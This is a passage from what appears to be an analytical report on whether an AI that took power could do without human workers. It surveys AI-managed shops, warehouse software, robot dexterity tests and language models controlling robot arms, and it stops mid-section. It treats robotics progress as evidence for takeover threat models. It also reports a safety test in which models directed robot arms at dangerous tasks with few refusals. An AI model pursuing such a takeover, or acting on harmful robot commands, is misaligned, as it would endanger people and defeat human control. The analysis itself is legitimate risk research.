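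One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory and reconsider whether to keep him. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company carried it out. Accounts of the earlier months conflict. The Next Web says Luna had given the worker warnings and extra training, while Entrepreneur says it responded to his lateness only with reassurance. LobsterBlog adds that Luna at first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after a human manager made clear that they wanted him dismissed.

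The shop also depended on Luna for ordinary sales. Two doctors visited while Luna was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorised to take their money. The doctors then spent about two weeks arranging to buy mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. A repair crew that waited for an AI's instructions in the same way would be unable to work whenever its connection failed, including when a power cut it was sent to fix had taken the connection down.

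Luna's leniency may have made the staff more willing to stay. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* describes a visit after the dismissal, when at least one part-time employee was still there. But leniency is easy for a manager that can lose $62,000 without going out of business. An AI that needed electricians during a storm couldn't give them all the night off. The shop therefore shows that some people will work under a lenient AI backed by a human company, but it doesn't test what they would do under a demanding one.

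### Warehouse and delivery workers managed by software

Simpler software has been managing people much more strictly for years. The Verge reported in 2019 that Amazon's system tracked how fast each warehouse worker handled items and could issue warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although supervisors could overrule it. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in just over a year. In 2021, The New York Times found that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers had been about 150% a year even before the pandemic, which is equivalent to replacing the whole hourly workforce every eight months.

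Many of those workers left for reasons unrelated to the software, such as pay and tiring work. But research that YeckehZaare reviews suggests that monitoring can damage cooperation. Gig workers who are monitored more report less trust, and people sometimes avoid tasks that require tracking. An AI that watched every movement of a worker's hands might give better instructions but have more trouble finding people willing to follow them.

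Workers also learn to manipulate the software. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at an airport near Washington switched off their apps at the same time. The apps registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers switched back on to collect the higher pay. They didn't need to understand the program in detail, because they could see how it responded and talk to one another in the car park. A more capable AI would probably detect this tactic, but it would still need drivers.

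Amazon can tolerate high turnover because new recruits learn the work quickly. If AI instruction eventually lets a beginner repair a transformer safely, an AI could tolerate high turnover too, and each trained electrician would gain much less power by refusing to work. Until then, an AI that lost its electricians would have to persuade or force them to return.

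## Laboratory tests of robot hands and the models trained to move them

If its electricians stopped working, an AI could try to replace them with robots. Today's robots would do most of an electrician's work badly, and it matters whether this is caused by their bodies or their control software, because software is faster to improve across many robots. Developers can copy better software onto thousands of existing robots in a day. Better hands require new designs, new tooling and months of production, which an AI short of helpers would struggle to arrange.

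### Why Brooks thinks robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots for homes and factories, thinks the main problem is touch. He describes two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much people rely on it. In one, a woman takes a match from its box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, researchers have numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

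Losing the feeling in her fingertips delayed her, but she still lit it. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, which gave her more sensory information than many robots have. The videos are good evidence that touch helps, but weaker evidence that dexterity is impossible without it.

Brooks's argument about data is stronger. Developers got remarkable results in speech recognition, image labelling and language models by letting neural networks find patterns in huge amounts of data. Robot companies hope to do the same for dexterity. Brooks replies that people had learned to capture sound, pictures and language long before any network learned from them. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to understand it.

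There is no established way to record, send or replay touch. In 2025, the robot makers Figure and Tesla were training their humanoids on video of people's hands, which records where the fingers go but not how hard they press. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that this could work, and expected it to take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy a humanoid with even minimal dexterity.

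His argument assumes that robots have no other way to get the information that touch provides. Within months, a set of household challenges cast doubt on that assumption.

### Fifteen household challenges

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, published fifteen challenges for humanoid robots, graded bronze, silver and gold. They included spreading peanut butter, using a key, and hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Brooks cited them as tasks any eight-year-old can do.

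Holson tried to choose tasks that would force engineers to use more than cameras and simple grippers. He expected the hardest to take up to a year and a half, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose robot policies, completed 11 of the 15 tasks in about three months.

Its robots had no force sensors. Holson explains that a wrist camera shows the gripper's rubber fingers and the object bending. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the policy can infer the force from images of the knife pressing into the bread. This is a good answer to the claim that robots can't learn such tasks from vision, but the method works only where the camera can see the contact, so it would help less with a bolt on the far side of a pump.

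The robots were also unreliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%. Average progress through a task, which gives credit for unfinished attempts, was 72%. The company had collected less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks and had not done everything it could to raise the success rate. Holson chose the tasks, so the company couldn't pick ones its robots already did well.

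For comparison, Physical Intelligence gave the same demonstrations to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. So experience with other physical tasks made a large difference, as Cotra would expect, although each new task still needed hours of its own demonstrations.

The robot couldn't complete two of the five gold-medal tasks because of its hardware. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. It did peel the orange with a metal tool, but using one broke Holson's rules. A narrower gripper or a simple tool might remove these limits without requiring a humanlike hand.

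The results led Holson to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six. He still thinks a robot trained on one sock and one table might fail with a different sock under different lighting. Each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

### Strength, joints, sensors and wear

Human hands are strong for their size. According to Inference Magazine, an average man can lift at least 20 kg in each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can lift 9 kg and the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered design, can lift 4 kg. The robot figures predate 2026. A weak hand matters less if the robot can pick up a power tool or swap the hand for a stronger gripper.

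Robot hands have nearly caught up with human hands in number of joints. A hand from the robot maker 1X has 25 degrees of freedom, about as many as a human hand. The XHAND 1 Pro-U, which the Chinese company ROBOTERA (2026) launched in November, has 16. But extra joints help only if the model controlling the hand can use them, and they add parts that can break.

The best touch sensors are still crude. *RealDexUMI* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand with a pressure sensor on each fingertip that supplies 40 readings, whereas a human fingertip has about 1,000 receptors. Human skin also detects stretching and temperature.

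Durability may matter more than any of these to an AI trying to survive without people. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. By contrast, the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 kinds of stiff two-fingered gripper.

More intelligence would help engineers design better hands, but they would still have to test them. Inference Magazine describes a British research programme that funds artificial muscles and touch-sensitive skins, and argues that simulations cannot fully replace seeing how a material holds up to a month of intense use. Even a superintelligent designer might have to wait for some test results.

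### People steering the same robot

If a person can do a job by steering a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job, as in Cotra's dishwasher example. The robotics company Positronic runs a public test, PhAIL, in which people and policies do the same job with the same arm and gripper. *Introducing PhAIL* explains that most tests measure success at household tasks, but businesses want to know how much work a robot will do and how often it will need help. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) describes a robot arm with a two-finger gripper that moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. He trained four policies on the same thirteen hours of demonstrations. A computer chose which policy ran next, and the supervisor didn't know which one it was.

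People steering the robot averaged 10.5 seconds per item, while the two best policies, from Physical Intelligence and the chipmaker NVIDIA, averaged about 77. These averages count each item the robot loses as four minutes, so they reflect failures as well as speed. Arkhangelskiy puts ordinary human pace, presumably with bare hands, at about 2.7 seconds per item. On these figures, people took about four times as long when working through the robot, and replacing the person with a policy made the average about seven times longer still. Control was therefore the larger problem in May 2026, at least for this simple job.

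Policies have improved a lot since then. On the PhAIL leaderboard, people steering the robot reach 94.7% reliability, while the best model reaches 71.2% but works faster. That model belongs to the FLUX-mimic family, which builds on a model that has already learned something about how objects move by learning to generate video. According to its developer, mimic robotics, FLUX-mimic can learn some tasks from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, while earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more.

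The remaining gap in reliability comes mostly from control, since people get much better results when they control the same arm and gripper. A model can be faster than a person steering a robot and still be slower than a person using their own hands.

Poor teleoperation can also make a robot hand look worse than it is. Xu and colleagues had operators control the same robot hand with two different gloves to pick up tea with tweezers. The first was a commercial glove that tracked the operators' fingers, and software translated the movements into commands for the robot. Operators could twist off a cap with this setup but did badly with the tweezers. They did much better with a glove whose joints matched the robot's one for one, which showed that the translation had caused the poor results, not the hand.

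### Training with and without touch

Physical Intelligence showed that robots can do a surprising amount without touch, but it did not show whether touch would have raised its 52% success rate. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of touch on eight tasks. They trained policies on 200 demonstrations of each task and ran 20 trials per task. The policies succeeded in 142 of 160 trials (88.75%) with fingertip readings and in 112 of 160 (70%) without them.

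The effect of touch varied a lot between tasks. Grasping several objects worked every time with or without it. On a task with an egg, the policy succeeded 14 times with touch and 12 times without, a difference that could easily be chance. But on plug insertion, where the hand tends to hide the socket, successes fell from 17 with touch to 9 without.

Another change to the training data lowered success even more, to 51.25%. When a robot hand closes on a plug, its fingers stop at the surface but its motors keep pushing. Xu and colleagues normally record both the command to keep closing and the position where the fingers stop. In this test, they trained the policies to reproduce only the positions, though the policies still had touch. Video of a person's hand also shows positions without the intended force, so this result supports Brooks's doubts about learning from video.

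These policies had only one camera, mounted in the hand, and learned each task only from demonstrations of that task. A model with more cameras or broader training might depend less on touch.

NVIDIA has since come close to Brooks's example. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that the company introduced GR00T 2, a model for controlling robots, in November 2026. For one demonstration, people wore frames on their hands that recorded their finger movements and the force at their fingertips while they handled real objects. Developers trained GR00T 2 on these recordings and ran it on a two-armed robot with XHAND hands.

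According to ROBOTERA, the robot struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water in 75% of attempts. It prepared banana yogurt in 60% of attempts and scooped granola in 80%. Brooks was right that force data would be useful, but developers have started to collect it sooner than his timetable might suggest.

### Learning one job from another

Repair work depends heavily on transfer, the ability to apply skills learned on one task to another. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of it in simulation, using 30 tasks for humanlike hands sorted into six families. In one family, a policy gets 50 demonstrations of pressing each of four buttons, including one on a desk lamp and one on a phone. It then gets only eight demonstrations of pressing a monitor's power button.

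The best of six policies, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of attempts across all 30 tasks. That figure combines 24 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, where π0.5 succeeded 27.5% of the time, and six new tasks, where it succeeded 12.3% of the time and no policy averaged more than 15%. The policies transferred poorly to new tasks, but they also failed most attempts at the tasks they had practised.

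The practice on related tasks raised π0.5's success on the new tasks slightly, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In some cases, eight demonstrations plus related practice worked as well as 16 to 32 demonstrations alone.

Assembly, which includes inserting a plug, was especially hard in Cheng and colleagues' tests, where no policy averaged more than 5.3% success on the practised assembly tasks. Xu and colleagues' real robot inserted its plug 85% of the time, but it had four times as many demonstrations of that one task. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately varied the lighting, camera and layout. The best policy they tested dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

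Moving a skill to a different robot arm can be much easier. Xu and colleagues ran one policy for putting an object in a drawer on three different arms with the same hand and camera. It succeeded in 75 to 85% of trials without retraining. An AI that gained control of a mixed fleet of robots could therefore share skills between them quickly if they used a standard hand.

### Epoch AI's ratings

In February 2026, Epoch AI published *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of what robots could do without human control. Rivière and Denain chose specific tasks and judged each by the best robot they could find, whatever its shape. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, then gave each task one of five ratings: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment or production deployment.

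| Task | Rating | What robots had done by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect three types of cable inside a PC case | Significant limits in lab | Inserted cables into ports that were easy to reach. No robot had attempted the whole job. |
| Assemble an unfamiliar piece of flat-pack furniture | Early research stage | Held one type of plank in position while a person did the screwing |
| Insert small, unfamiliar objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Inserted particular keys, earphones and shoelaces, usually three to five times slower than a person |

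Rivière and Denain rated cooking simple meals as early research. They rated cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash as having significant limits. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom were further along, rated as validated in the lab, and had the best evidence of transfer among the household tasks. One of Physical Intelligence's models had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not trained in. But mistakes matter less in folding laundry than in fitting a server's cables, where they can stop the server.

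Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider transfer a bigger obstacle than speed because a robot can work 20 hours a day. A robot five times slower than a person would then do four hours of human work a day, so two could replace someone who works eight hours. Robots this slow might be good enough for wiring new racks, but they would be much less useful when a cooling pump had failed and the servers were overheating.

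Some of this is already out of date. If people steer the PhAIL robot about as fast as they did in May, the leading model, which is faster than they are, must be less than four times slower than a person using bare hands. That puts it near the fast end of Epoch AI's range. Rivière and Denain also expected general-purpose language models to help mainly with planning and understanding tasks, but some now operate robot arms themselves.

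Docca reports that researchers, who long used simulation mainly to teach robots to walk, now use it to teach them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Robots can practise in simulation without wearing out their hands. The ratings for cables and small insertions may therefore be too low by now, although plugging in a cable on an open bench is still easier than inside a crowded PC case.

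### What a success rate leaves out

Twenty trials don't measure reliability very precisely. A robot that inserts a plug 17 times out of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate from 64% to 95%. Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 papers on robot policies and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per task and none reported a confidence interval. He calculates that measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 trials.

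That many trials would take a lot of time and equipment. The start-up Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. The set-up also affects the result. In PhAIL, one policy's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and a bin were on the same side or opposite sides.

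Developers often tune robots for particular tasks, so a high score on one task may mean little for another. At a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, a robot beat the human world record for the 100 metres, but the robots in that race stopped by running into a barrier, and one caught fire. Understanding Robots adds that almost nobody has independently tested the best American robot models.

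Results also depend on the choice of tasks. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about half the time on Holson's household challenges, but the company had trained them on each challenge. FLUX 3 Action, which appears from its name to be related to PhAIL's leading model, ranks only sixth on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard. It succeeded in 49% of trials in one group of tasks and 28% in another.

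Repairs usually take many steps, so small failure rates compound. A robot that succeeds at each step 88.75% of the time will get through ten steps without a mistake only about 30% of the time. If it can notice each mistake and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, it will complete all ten about 88% of the time. Whether mistakes do permanent damage can therefore matter more than how often they happen.

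A short trial also can't reveal faults that take months to appear. Some of Agility Robotics' older humanoids occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually moved out of position. In a laboratory, people are there to deal with such problems. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a presentation of PhAIL's early results, reported that the best model in April averaged about four minutes between human assists. An AI running a power station without people would have to send another robot to help, and that robot might soon need help too.

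## Tests of general-purpose language models operating robots

An AI running a power station would need its robots to do many different jobs. Training a separate policy for each job would take a long time, so the AI might operate the robots itself instead. During 2026, general-purpose language models went from failing almost completely at operating robots to beating specialist robot policies in several tests.

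### One model for every connected robot

Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares a language model operating a robot to a puppeteer. Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have customised for that type of robot, so skill spreads slowly and only to robots that somebody has chosen to improve. A language model runs in a data centre and isn't tuned to any one body. Connecting a robot to it might take only a software update that lets the robot send sensor readings and receive commands, with no new motors, sensors or chips. Every connected robot would then improve whenever the model did.

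Isola's argument is about how quickly skill could spread, and doesn't assume that the skill already exists. He wrote in September 2026 that language models were still far worse at controlling robots than dedicated systems. The models are slow, internet connections add to the delay, and hackers might exploit those connections. He expects engineers to overcome the delays and the unreliability.

If he is right, an AI that no longer had human electricians could put any connected robot to work almost immediately. But it would be limited to existing robots and the hands they were built with, and the robots' owners could disconnect them.

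### From an instruction to a movement

Early systems used language models only as planners. In 2022, Google's SayCan used one to break a task into steps, such as fetching a rag before wiping up a spill, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Models in late 2025 still struggled to choose simple steps. Jacobs's *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* describes a test in which models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through the stages of passing somebody the butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people.

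Newer harnesses let the model decide exactly where the robot's gripper goes. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues built one at Apple, called AMP1, and describe it in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026). The model first writes a short program that fetches the instruction and the camera images. The harness uses depth readings to identify separate objects in the images and measure them. The model reasons about the scene, then writes code that produces a list of waypoints for a movement. Each waypoint gives the gripper's position and angle, an arrival time, and whether the gripper should be open or closed.

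The harness calculates the joint angles and checks that the arm can reach every point without moving too fast. If the arm can't, the model receives the reason and rewrites the plan. Otherwise the arm moves, and the model uses new images to check whether the movement worked.

AMP1 includes no ready-made routine for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model has to work these out each time. In one trial, the model had to put a yellow block in a bowl but couldn't see the block. It reasoned that an upturned mug was probably hiding the block, moved the mug and found the block behind it.

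The cable policy at Analog Devices corrected its movement five times a second. A model using AMP1 can't correct a movement until the arm has finished it, and may then reason for many seconds before the next one. It makes far fewer decisions, but uses much more knowledge and reasoning in each.

### Almost no success in July 2026

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested twelve models, including some from OpenAI and Google. In one test, models controlled a simulated arm to do kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, they received new images and force readings from the gripper. Each model completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. The newer models often got the gripper to the right object but seldom grasped it.

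The models did worse still with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. No model ever got it to stand up from the floor, even though Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models generated their responses. Controlling legs in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and without a pause the models could produce only one every few seconds. Slow commands are much less of a problem for an arm bolted to a table, because it doesn't fall over between them.

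The models were also bad at judging where things were. The best model's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a marker across the gripper's camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. Models made similar mistakes with real robots. One that was steering a four-legged robot saw its target reflected in a glass door and ran the robot at the door until somebody stopped it.

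Berman and colleagues also let the models supervise a specialist policy, accepting or changing each movement it proposed. The models did far better this way than when they controlled the arm directly. But on familiar tasks, the policy did better with no supervisor, because the models overruled correct movements. On three new tasks that the policy could never complete alone, the strongest model succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A general model was therefore already useful on tasks the specialist could not do, and a robot doing unfamiliar repairs would often face such tasks.

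### Real arms in September

By September, newer models were completing tasks on real hardware. Robocurve, a company that tests robot intelligence, connected language models to two robot arms with a list price of $2,999 each. It was testing safety, so the tasks were dangerous, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or a power bank into a pot of water. According to *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Tom's Hardware), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. MolmoAct2, a specialist policy, completed 6 of 71.

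These tasks need little precision, since a power bank can land anywhere in the pot. But the arms were cheap, and neither general model had a policy made for those arms. Claude always refused a task that involved stabbing a doll, but on the other tasks the two general models attempted 158 of 160 trials. This suggests that anyone giving orders to robots through these models would have met few refusals.

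The arms were less dependable, and about 8% of the trials ended because one overheated. A better model might prevent this by moving the arm more gently, but it couldn't repair the arm.

### Apple's 108 trials

Bagherieh and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 control of an industrial-style arm with three cameras and a two-finger gripper. They chose twelve tasks and ran each nine times, spread over three copies of the robot that differed in background, cabling and wear. The model had no demonstrations or practice.

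| Controller | Successes in 108 trials | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with AMP1 | 104 | 280 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action (specialist) | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5 (specialist) | 30 | 62 seconds |

Claude averaged 280 seconds on the trials it completed, spending 211 of them reasoning and 69 moving the arm. Its average isn't quite comparable with those of the two specialist controllers, because each average covers only the trials that controller completed, and Claude completed harder ones. But Claude was also much slower on easy tasks. All three controllers put a cube and a banana in a bowl every time, but the specialists took 26 and 30 seconds, while Claude took 182.

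In two of Claude's four failures, some cubes missed the plate when Claude poured them. In the other two, a bowl rolled off the table.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialists. If the arm hit something and stopped, Claude could clear the error and try again, while a specialist's trial ended there. Bagherieh and colleagues also ran Claude without this ability, and it succeeded in 94 trials, which is fairer to compare with the specialists' 49 and 30 and still a very large lead. But an AI that had to work without people would benefit from clearing its own errors, so 104 is the better guide to what it could do.

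The sample is small for any single task. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends exact confidence intervals. By that method, a system that succeeds in nine of nine attempts could have a true success rate as low as 66%. For all 108 trials together, the interval is about 91 to 99%.

### Why the results improved so much

The rise from 5.5% to 96% in about four months came partly from better models and partly from differences between the two studies' harnesses and tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which was tested in both studies, succeeded in no more than 5.5% of Anthropic's kitchen tasks. With the AMP1 harness, it succeeded in 35.2% of attempts at RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. Since the model was the same, that increase must have come from a better harness, easier tasks or both. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 in the same harness raised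 success to 82.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.6%.

Bagherieh and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness, but their own comparison with another harness casts doubt on this. With that harness, NVIDIA's Astranomy, the model outputs one small movement at a time and can't run code. On 30 of the RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 25.3% of the time with Astranomy and 84.7% with AMP1, a bigger gap than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5.

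Poor results with one harness are therefore weak evidence that a model can't control robots. This matters for takeover risk because better software around an existing model could make it much more capable in the physical world, and a sufficiently capable AI could write that software itself.

The tasks also favoured a model that reasons well. Many of Apple's real trials depended on understanding the instruction, such as moving every tool except the hammer, or remembering which cup covered a yellow cube. FLUX 3 Action never succeeded on four of the twelve tasks but did as well as Claude on the two simplest. Understanding Robots found the same pattern in RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly topped the RoboDojo ranking because it was excellent at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It struggled with tasks that required precision, such as inserting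 tubes into a rack, and the best specialists did better on those.

None of Apple's twelve tasks involved a plug, a screw or a cable.

### Poor cameras and borrowed notes

Two of Apple's simulated experiments are relevant to Isola's argument. A model that has to operate whatever robots it can find may lack good sensors or accurate camera positions. When Bagherieh and colleagues removed the depth readings and camera positions, Opus 5.5's success on RoboLab fell only from 82.8% to 75.8%. It worked out the missing geometry by comparing images taken from different places, which required about 50% more model calls. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from 51.6% to 10.7%, which suggests that only strong models can cope with a badly equipped robot.

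The other experiment let the model practise and keep notes. The model attempted each RoboDojo task up to 48 times, received only a success or failure result after each attempt, and saved whatever text and code it found useful. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4% to 84.1%. In a task that involved standing up a Mahjong tile, it compared images from a failed and a successful attempt, inferred that the tile had to be the right way up, and added this to its notes.

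Other models could use the notes. Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% after its own practice but 42.7% with notes that Opus 5.5 had written. Thousands of robots could therefore share one robot's lessons as a small file, without anyone retraining a model. The notes also helped with tasks that the model hadn't tried, though all 42 tasks used the same simulated two-armed robot. Lessons about that robot's reach and joints would be less useful to a different kind of robot. Bagherieh and colleagues kept the best of five practice runs for each task, so a single run would probably do somewhat worse.

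### Making do with two fingers

A more intelligent controller can partly make up for a clumsy hand. Apple's gripper opens to 8.5 cm, so it can't close around a large pomegranate. In simulation, the model sometimes pinned the fruit against something heavier, slid the open gripper underneath and lifted it. On the real robot, it pushed a bowl partway over an edge that the gripper could reach, and used a wooden spoon to tip over a mustard bottle that was out of reach.

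People with one hand in plaster use similar tricks. The tricks suggest that an AI wouldn't always need humanlike fingers. That would help it, because simple grippers are already common and tough. But nearly half of the models' remaining failures on RoboLab came from objects too heavy or awkwardly shaped for a two-finger gripper.

Fine contact work is harder to solve by planning. In one task, the arm stopped short while placing an object on a shelf, and the model inferred that there was another shelf above, out of view. It could detect a jammed plug in the same way. But a person frees a jammed plug with many small adjustments, feeling the result of each one almost immediately. A model that stops to reason after every adjustment would be extremely slow, and it might bend a pin before it could react. Touch sensors improved plug insertion in the laboratory tests described earlier, but they would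 be of little use to a controller that reads them only between movements.

The model could write a fast program for the robot to run. For a stuck plug, the program could be a routine like the spiral search at Analog Devices, and the model would step in only if the search failed. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest producing fast local controllers like this but haven't yet shown that the controllers can handle difficult contact.

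### Waiting for the model

Slow reasoning does little harm if nothing moves in the meantime, but it's a serious problem if a part is slipping or a pipe is leaking. Apple's model typically reasoned for more than three minutes when it succeeded, although with enough chips it could reason about several robots at once.

Better harnesses can reduce the waiting. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average cost of $164 in AI processing. Robocurve then let it adjust the robot's speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response each time. With these changes, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and a cost of about $13 each.

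At $30 an hour, $13 pays for about 25 minutes of a person's work, which is more than enough time to stand up three bottles. The price itself would not matter to an AI that had taken power, but it partly reflects the chips the model uses. An AI short of electricity or chips would have to choose between controlling robots and running more copies of itself.

In *Robotics Harness Optimization*, a language model writes and improves the control program in advance, and the robot then runs a fixed version. This is faster because it avoids most of the waiting for the model to respond. An earlier system had called the model up to 66 times in one attempt. However, no language model is monitoring the robot if something unexpected happens while the fixed program runs.

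A robot that depends on a remote model also stops if its connection fails. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that robots would probably still need a small model on board for this reason. A robot would need one to repair a broken network cable that carried its own connection.

### A humanoid with mixed abilities

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on physical robot arms in October 2026 and on a simulated humanoid in November. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the humanoid test, which used the Unitree G1. No model could make this robot stand up in Anthropic's study, but this time a separate controller kept it balanced and the models wrote code to direct it. Each of nine models had five practice attempts per task and could keep its notes, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different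 rooms, lighting and layouts.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model could walk the robot around packages to a goal without moving them. Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor.

Handling everyday objects was much harder. Across 90 attempts, the nine models got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong explains that grasping was the main weakness. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

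A robot that can't load laundry might still be useful in a factory. The cart task looks more like industrial assembly than laundry does, and the leading model never failed at it. But the part was rigid and the task was always the same, so this success may not carry over to data centres, which have many cables and hoses that bend as clothes do.

### Whole jobs

Robots' Last Exam, whose developers published its first results on 28 November 2026, tests whether AI models can use robots to do complete jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café. The jobs come from an American database of occupations and take place in simulated shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. According to the Vietnamese news report *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc* (Báo Mới), nine models attempted 16 of these jobs by controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and none completed any of them.

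The developers also ran the workflows in an easier form, with free-floating grippers and a camera that could move anywhere. In this form, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. So the models could sometimes plan and carry out a whole workflow, but not when the robot's shoulders and elbows limited its reach.

With only 16 workflows, a model that finishes one in ten on average would still fail all of them nearly a fifth of the time. It is much less likely that all nine models failed every workflow through bad luck.

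Fable 5.2 did far better on short tasks that started from a prepared scene, completing 46 of 80. Long jobs are harder partly because errors compound. If one failure ruins the job, a robot with a 98% chance of success at each step will finish a 50-step job about 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 95% of the time.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
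| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Fable's 46 out of 80 is a 57.5% success rate on the short tasks. If each step of a workflow were as hard as one of those tasks, Fable would complete five steps in a row about 6% of the time.

This calculation underestimates the success rate of a robot that can notice and correct its mistakes. With one retry per step, such a robot would complete all 50 steps about 98% of the time instead of 36%. General models seem well suited to this, since they can work out why a movement failed and try something else. However, retrying can't fix some mistakes, such as breaking a dish. A robot might also not notice a mistake until a later step fails.

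Once a robot performs each step of a long job almost reliably, a small improvement in each step can take it from usually failing the job to usually finishing it. Robots might therefore score zero on whole workflows for a long time and then improve very quickly, which would give people relying on AI's clumsiness little warning.

### How fast the models are improving

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. Playground, which ranks robot policies, measures progress by the odds that the leading policy will outscore π0, the best policy in its index in October 2024. For two years, those odds doubled about every five months. Since September 2026, they have doubled about every five weeks, and the odds that GPT-6.2 Astra will outscore π0 are now about 100 to 1.

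This doesn't mean that robots are a hundred times better, because a policy could beat π0 on almost every benchmark and still fail most of the tasks. The recent trend also covers less than three months, and most of the rise came from two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, within eight days. A doubling time based on so few points could change a lot with the next release.

Other figures from Playground suggest that the acceleration is real but less dramatic. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the leading policy now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Over the year before that, the share had risen only from 17% to 25%. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress during that year, but the leading policy's odds of success on them then rose 21-fold.

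The newest leading models do much better with robots than their coding scores predict, so Playground believes that AI companies have started training their general models specifically to use robots. If so, early gains may be large but soon run out. Companies might also be training on tasks that resemble the robot benchmarks, in which case the benchmark scores would overstate how well the models handle an unfamiliar machine.

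On one set of real-robot tests, the top language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes roughly 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that the top model would complete about nine in ten after another year of progress at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the slower pace of the previous two years. Neither projection deserves much confidence, because the recent pace is based on so few releases. Even a robot that completed nine in ten of these tasks would complete ten in a row only about a third of the time.

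## Records from robots at work

Robots already do commercial work in factories and warehouses, where they fail far less often than language models do on whole jobs in simulation. But companies pick these jobs because robots can do them, and often arrange the workplace to suit the robots.

### What working robots do

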